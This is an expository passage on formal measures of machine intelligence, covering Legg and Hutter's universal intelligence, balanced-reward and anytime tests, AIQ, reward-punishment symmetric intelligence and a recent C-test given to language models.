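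Legg and Hutter's class already allows such differences because, as Hibbard notes, they combined the time weights with the rewards. An environment may give no reward for a thousand steps while its observations reveal what it will reward later. But difficult environments don't have to delay their rewards, and an environment with a grace period usually needs a longer program than the same environment without one. The objection therefore still applies in a weaker form, because learning does affect the score, but how much it counts depends on how the weights happen to be distributed across environments.

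Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, later proposed a measure that ignores early luck and any finite run of early mistakes. He observes that we give people time to learn before judging their intelligence. In his test, the agent faces opponents that output one bit per step and tries to predict each bit. It passes against an opponent if, from some step onwards, it predicts every bit correctly. In the version for machines with finitely many internal states, the score is the largest m for which the agent passes against all opponents with at most m states. A second number, t, records how many steps this takes. The test is narrower, however, because it covers only prediction.

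### Who decides how far ahead the agent should look?

With an explicit discount, a designer who wants a more patient agent raises γ. Universal intelligence has no such parameter, but it still has a preference over time, and part of that preference is familiar. Consider an environment that pays 1 if the agent takes a certain action at step k, and never pays otherwise. A program for it needs to specify k and a fixed amount besides, so for some constant c the environment has a weight of at least

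2^(−c) · 2^(−K(k))

The second factor is Hutter's universal discount. The measure therefore gives step k at least a constant fraction of the weight that the universal discount would give it. The steps with the most weight are again those whose numbers have short descriptions. An agent that ignores everything beyond some fixed step permanently loses part of the score.

This is a reasonable result for a definition meant to favour no particular time scale, but it is less convenient for a designer who cares about an agent's performance over, say, the next thousand steps. Legg and Hutter removed the explicit discount parameter, so the designer has nowhere to enter that number. The time preference now depends partly on the choice of universal computer. To change it, the designer would have to choose another universal computer, whose effect is hard to foresee, or admit fewer environments.

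### Does a highest score exist?

Legg and Hutter write the upper limit of universal intelligence as

max_π Υ(π) = Υ(AIXI)

and in 2006 they described AIXI's maximality as easy to prove. Here AIXI has to mean the version without a discount that considers only reward-summable environments. The equation also presupposes that some policy attains the highest score. With bounded rewards and a summable discount, the compactness argument guarantees this, because rewards after step t can never add more than Γ_t. A limit on the total gives no such guarantee. The delay example pays t/(t+1) once, so it is reward-summable, and it has no best policy.

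The delay example is only one environment in the sum, but it is enough to make Υ a discontinuous function of the policy, so the extreme value theorem does not apply. Let w be the example's weight, and consider the policies that wait and then collect at step n. As n grows, the example's contribution to their scores approaches w, but it contributes 0 to the score of their limit, the policy that waits forever. Other environments cannot offset this loss, because every policy that agrees with the limit policy for the first N steps earns the same reward over those steps, and later rewards are never negative. The score therefore drops by at least w in the limit.

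This gap in the argument leaves open whether a maximum exists, because averaging can restore a best policy. Suppose the agent is in either the delay example or a version in which the offer expires after step 10, each with weight 1/2. Collecting at step 10 earns 10/11, or about 0.91, in both. Waiting longer earns at most 1/2 on average, so collecting at step 10 is optimal. If the delay example has weight 0.95 instead, waiting can bring the average as close to 0.95 as the agent likes, so again no policy is best.

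For every step T, the universal class contains a version of the delay example that expires at T, with a weight of at least a constant times 2^(−K(T)). The combined weight of the versions that expire at step t or later falls more slowly than 1/t, whereas an agent in the delay example can gain at most 1/(t+1) by waiting beyond step t. A mixture of the delay example and these versions alone therefore has a best time to collect. But the class also contains environments that give reward only after step T, and these favour waiting. Which effect is larger may depend on the universal computer, and the compactness argument cannot settle it.

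Much of the theory does not need a policy that achieves the maximum score. No score exceeds 1, because the weights 2^(−K) add up to at most 1 and so do the rewards in each environment. The scores therefore have a least upper bound, some policies come arbitrarily close to it, and comparisons between particular agents are unaffected. It remains unproved that a policy reaching this bound exists, and therefore that AIXI reaches it.

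Requiring each environment separately to meet a stricter condition would close the gap without a common discount. Under this uniform condition, which Lattimore and Hutter adopted in 2013, the largest expected future reward that any policy can achieve goes to zero over time. With finitely many actions and percepts, the value in each environment is then a continuous function of the policy. Since no value exceeds 1 and the weights have a finite total, the weighted sum is also continuous, so a best policy exists. The condition sets no limit on how slowly the rewards in each environment arrive. It excludes the delay example and the single reward that stays available forever, but allows every environment obtained from a discounted one.

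## Should an intelligence test use balanced rewards instead of summable ones?

Limiting total reward to 1 works in a definition but is awkward in a test. A tester sees only finitely many steps, and in most reward-summable environments the first few steps carry most of the reward, before the agent has had time to learn. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore dropped the limit in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). In their test, rewards can be negative, a random agent's expected total reward is zero, and the score is an average.

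### From a definition to a test

Universal intelligence adds up infinitely many environments, each of which lasts forever, using weights that no program can compute. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead draw a sample S of N environments and stop each one after n steps. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that also counts computing time:

Kt^max(μ, n) = min_p [ℓ(p) + log(longest response time of p within n steps)]

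Here p ranges over the programs for μ, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. With logarithms to base 2, a 40-bit program that needs at most 1,024 computing steps per response has a complexity of 50. The chance of drawing an environment falls as 2^(−Kt^max), so environments that respond slowly are rare.

Many simple environments are useless for a test because the agent's actions don't affect its reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admit only *reward-sensitive* environments. After any sequence of actions, there must be two continuations of the same length, at most n steps, that earn different total rewards. Some actions may still be irreversible, but the agent can't reach a heaven or hell where its actions no longer affect its reward. Draughts fails this condition because in some positions every move loses. A tester could make it reward-sensitive by scoring a loss in 45 moves higher than a loss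 in 25.

The next change concerns the total. If rewards can never add up to more than 1, the average over n steps is at most 1/n, so after 1,000 steps no agent's average exceeds 0.001. Without the limit, positive rewards pile up, and every agent's total rises with the length of the test, even if it acts at random. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore let rewards range from −1 to 1 and require each environment to be *balanced*, which means that for an agent acting at random

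E[r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …] = 0

They require this only in the limit, so an environment that gives every agent a reward of 1 for 100 steps and then −1 for 100 steps would pass, although a random agent averages 1 if the test stops halfway. Hernández-Orallo (2009), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, gives a stricter definition, under which a random agent's expected total reward is zero whenever the test stops and however fast the agent acts. A test that may end at any moment needs this stricter definition.

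The resulting score is

Υ(π) = (1/(N·n)) · Σ_{μ∈S} Φ(n, Kt^max(μ, n)) · (r_1 + … + r_n)

The factor Φ decreases with trial length and increases with environment complexity, to correct for long trials being easier and complex environments being harder. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe do not specify Φ and expect any choice to be disputed.

A test can use negative rewards without hurting its subject. For example, an ape could receive no fruit for a reward near −1, one piece for a reward near 0 and two pieces for a reward near 1.

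### A random robot that beats a competent one

In an example from Hernández-Orallo's 2009 paper, a ball appears alternately in one of two cells, and a robot can press one of three buttons. Pressing the button that matches the ball's cell earns 0.1, and any other press earns 0. The third button never matches. One robot presses the first button three times a second, and another presses buttons at random ten times a second. After 30 seconds, the first robot has earned 4.5 and the random one has earned 10. Even a robot that always pressed the right button three times a second would have earned only 9.

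The environment becomes balanced if each wrong press gives a reward of −0.05. A random press is right a third of the time, so its expected reward is 0.1/3 − 2 · 0.05/3 = 0.

| Robot | Presses | Total before balancing | Total after balancing | Average after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first button | 90 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.025 |
| Always the right button | 90 | 9 | 9 | 0.1 |

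The new reward is 1.5 times the old one, minus 0.05. This changes the robots' ranking because the 0.05 is subtracted at every press, and the random robot presses most. The ranking would stay the same if the robots all pressed equally often.

Even with balanced rewards, a fast agent can outscore a more skilled one. A robot that presses the right button 40% of the time has an expected reward of 0.01 per press. At a hundred presses a second, its expected total after half a minute is 30, more than three times that of the robot that is always right. Averaging the reward over presses ranks them correctly, with 0.01 for the fast robot and 0.1 for the one that is always right.

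### Stopping while ahead

An agent can also game an average reward without learning anything or knowing when the test will end. Suppose each action of a random agent earns +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent acts very fast until its total is positive, then does nothing for the rest of the test. Half the time its first reward is +1, and it keeps an average of 1. Otherwise it continues until its total reaches 1, which eventually happens with probability 1. Hernández-Orallo puts its expected average at 0.58, and the exact figure is π/2 − 1, or about 0.57. If it has time for 10,000 actions, the chance that its total never becomes positive is about 0.8%.

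His correction shortens the record of an agent that has stopped acting. If the agent has completed n_τ actions by the time τ when the test ends, and the last of them came at time t_last, the score is the average of only the first n* rewards, where

n* = ⌊n_τ · t_last/τ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. An agent that wins with its first action and then stops has n* = 0 at any later time, so its score is 0. An agent that earns −1, −1, +1, +1, +1 in the first second and then stops has an average of 0.2 at that moment. A second later, n* is 2 and its score is −1. If it stays stopped long enough, n* and the score both reach 0. Hernández-Orallo proves that under this rule no random agent that eventually stops can have a positive score in the limit.

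Agents can still gain a little by choosing when to pause. The rule also hurts an agent whose decisions keep getting slower. If each action takes longer than all the previous ones together, the score just before the next action leaves out more than half of the record.

Hernández-Orallo lists twelve requirements for a score, such as giving a random agent the same result at any speed. His corrected average in balanced environments meets eleven of them, and total reward in reward-summable environments meets five. However, he drew up the list himself, and total reward meets the one requirement that his average fails, resistance to timing tricks, because an agent whose rewards are never negative cannot raise its total by pausing.

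### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also wanted a test that gives a rough score early and a better one later, even if the tester doesn't know in advance how fast or capable the agent is. Their *anytime test* starts with a complexity of 1 and a time slot of one microsecond. In each round it picks an unused environment of about the current complexity and records the agent's average reward R for that slot. It then multiplies the complexity by 1 + R/2 and the time slot by 1.5. The final score is the average of the recorded rewards. Harder environments come with longer slots, so the test doesn't use Φ.

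Tying the change in complexity to the size of the reward discourages agents from failing deliberately. If any negative reward lowered the complexity, an agent could alternate between rewards of 1 and −0.01 on easy environments and average about 0.5. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 raises the complexity by half, and the agent needs a reward of −2/3 to return it to its previous level, which leaves an average of 1/6.

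Speed matters a lot in a short test. In the first four minutes the agent goes through about 46 environments, and 35 of these last less than a second. A person who needs a second per action gets 0 in those 35. Even if the person averages 0.5 in the other 11, their score is only 0.12. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe offer a second version of the test that counts steps instead of seconds, but it takes much longer with a slow agent.

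### People and Q-learning take the test

*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes how the anYnt project turned these ideas into working prototypes. The prototypes' environments are small networks of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move through them in the same repeating pattern and leave positive and negative rewards behind. A random agent is as likely to run into one as the other, so the environment is balanced by construction.

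In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test, without the adaptive steps, to 20 students and staff of a university department. Each person played seven environments with 3 to 9 cells, for 20 to 80 steps each, without being told which character was which. The researchers ran the same tests on Q-learning, a program that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse in more complex environments, with correlations of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people.

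Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought it more likely that the test was not general enough than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They had tuned Q-learning on environments of this kind, trying 400 combinations of settings. The best discount factor was 0.35, which puts 65% of the weight on the next reward. A program that barely looks ahead could therefore do well, which suggests that the environments required little planning.

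*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) reports a companion experiment that ran Q-learning for longer, 10,000 steps, beside three simpler agents. In one environment with eight cells, a random agent ended near 0, and a "follower" that stepped towards Good whenever Good was next to it came close to 0.5. Q-learning started slowly but reached about 0.63. An "oracle" that could foresee Good's next move reached about 0.83. With more cells, Q-learning took longer to overtake the follower.

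### AIQ

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original measure with their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They draw programs at random, run the agent once in each, and average the total rewards. They no longer need the weights 2^(−K), because random drawing produces short programs more often than long ones.

Their reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight instructions, plus one they added that writes a random symbol. Rewards lie between −100 and 100. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. Trials have a fixed length and no discount, because geometric discounting would give the least weight to the late steps, when an agent has learned the most.

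For most agents they sampled 10,000 programs per test. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the expected order:

1. Random, with a score of 0.
2. Freq, which mostly repeats the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), the basic form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
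6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that plans by sampling possible futures.

In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower. The order of the others stayed the same, but MC-AIXI did worse relative to them because its more elaborate model takes longer to learn. So the winner can depend on the length of the trial, which means the tester is again choosing the horizon. When Legg and Veness tried discounting, the results resembled those of shorter trials.

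AIQ gives random agents a score of zero without balancing any single environment. The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign, so a random agent that does well in one program does equally badly in the reversed version.

### Symmetric universal intelligence

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) applies the same approach to the theoretical measure. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and every agent's expected total reward in an environment must exist and lie between −1 and 1.

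For a history h, let h̄ be the same history with the sign of every reward reversed. The *dual* π̄ of an agent π does after h what π would do after h̄, so it pursues punishment with the same skill that π applies to reward. The dual μ̄ of an environment gives a reward of −r where μ, after the reversed history, would give r. Reversing both changes only the signs of the rewards:

V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

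The condition on the universal machine is K(μ) = K(μ̄) for every computable environment μ, so that reversing the rewards never makes an environment harder to describe. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify any universal machine to meet this condition, given a suitable encoding of histories. Every program on the new machine starts with the keyword POS or NEG. After POS the program runs as before, and after NEG the machine reverses the rewards going in and coming out. The score of the dual agent is then

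Υ(π̄) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π̄, μ) = −Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ̄)) · V(π, μ̄) = −Υ(π)

The last step holds because the dual environments are the same collection in a different order.

For example, suppose "up" earns 1/4 and "down" earns −1/4 for three steps, after which all rewards are 0. A simple learner starts with "up", repeats an action that earned a positive reward, and switches after a negative one. Its dual also starts with "up" but switches after a positive reward and repeats after a negative one.

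| Agent | Original environment | Reversed environment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Its dual | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Always up | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so it scores 0 on a machine with the symmetry. On a machine without it, the agent's lucky gains and unlucky losses may not cancel. Giving enough weight to a simple environment that gives every agent a reward of 1 could even make every agent's score positive.

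Alexander and Hutter also argue informally that any measure of average performance should give an agent π and its dual π̄ opposite scores. An agent that tosses a coin at the start, then acts as π after heads and as π̄ after tails, should score the average of the two. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its own dual but makes no real difference to it, so its score should stay the same. If every agent with a non-zero score scores differently from its dual, the coin-tossing agent must score 0. The scores of π and π̄ then average to 0, so they must be opposite.

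The argument is persuasive about performance but less so about intelligence. Someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-false test must know the answers. Alexander and Hutter accept the absolute value of Υ as an equally valid measure of how consistently an agent can push its reward to an extreme. A user could benefit from an agent with a negative score by reversing its rewards, but would first have to know the score's sign. For some symmetric machines, no program can determine the sign, and it is an open question whether a program can do so for any symmetric machine.

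### Balanced or summable?

Balanced rewards with averaging have their clearest advantage when an agent learns late. A balanced version of the alternating environment gives the agent a reward of 1 for changing its action and −1 for repeating it.

| Agent | Summable rewards of 2^(−k), total | Balanced, average over 20 steps | Balanced, average over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
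| Learns after ten steps | 0.2505 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Lucky at first, then stuck | 0.375 | −0.75 | −0.95 |

The average separates the learner from the lucky agent, provided the trial lasts much longer than learning takes. But averaging over n steps requires a fixed lifetime with an arbitrary last step, and letting n grow without limit would bring back the problems of the long-run average. Alexander and Hutter's measure treats late learning much as Legg and Hutter's does, because it still adds up rewards whose expected total must converge. For example, if the reward at step k is ±2^(−k), learning the rule after ten steps is worth only about 0.001.

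The two approaches also admit different environments. If a deterministic environment with finitely many possible rewards is reward-sensitive, the agent can always find another non-zero reward within n steps. It can therefore collect infinitely many of them, and their sum cannot converge, so the environment cannot be reward-summable or meet Alexander and Hutter's condition on totals. The summable class excludes every task that gives reward at a steady rate, but includes pointless ones, such as an environment that gives a reward of 1 at the first step whatever the agent does. The balanced class excludes permanent traps and environments where a beginner does badly. Chess, for example, would need a new scoring system because a random player nearly always loses.

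Neither kind of condition is easy to check for an arbitrary program, though added code can enforce a limit on total reward. One can estimate balance over a fixed number of steps by running a random agent many times, and with 10,000 runs the standard error of its average reward is at most 0.01. Reward sensitivity is harder to check because it has to hold after every possible sequence of actions. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues note in their 2012 summary that filtering arbitrary environments for these properties would be very demanding or even impossible to compute. They therefore built environments that have the properties by design, but these form a much narrower class. The symmetric machine needs no filter for symmetry, but there is no general way to check that every agent's expected total in a given program stays between −1 and 1.

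Whether an environment is balanced also depends on what counts as acting at random. If the robot in the earlier example had a fourth button that never matched, a random press would be right only a quarter of the time and would lose 0.0125 on average. The environment would no longer be balanced, although the task had not changed. Alexander and Hutter's zero point does not depend on the list of actions in this way, since any agent that ignores rewards scores zero.

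### Tests without rewards

These prototypes date from 2011 and 2012. The Legg-Hutter score is still used as a theoretical measure. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues used it to treat intelligence as a continuum, so that they needed no exact threshold for human-level or superhuman AI. But the newest test in this family does not use rewards.

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) returns to the C-test, a set of sequence puzzles he first developed in the 1990s. The agent sees the start of a series and must continue it. One example begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia and follows the Mediterranean coast clockwise. A language model now serves as the reference machine. The difficulty of a puzzle is the fewest bits needed to encode a prompt that makes this model produce the right continuation, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes. The test includes a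 puzzle only if no rule of similar complexity fits the visible terms but continues the series differently.

Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. Their success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A reference model with 14 billion parameters was enough to certify puzzles that the strongest of the twelve could not solve.

A puzzle with one right answer needs no reward interval, discount or random baseline, but it also tests less. Legg and Veness had already criticized the original C-test because an agent that only continues sequences never has to explore. Game-based tests, including recent versions of the ARC benchmark of abstract puzzles, require interaction, but according to Hernández-Orallo, ARC's designers have mostly made the items by hand and set their difficulty by how well people perform on them.
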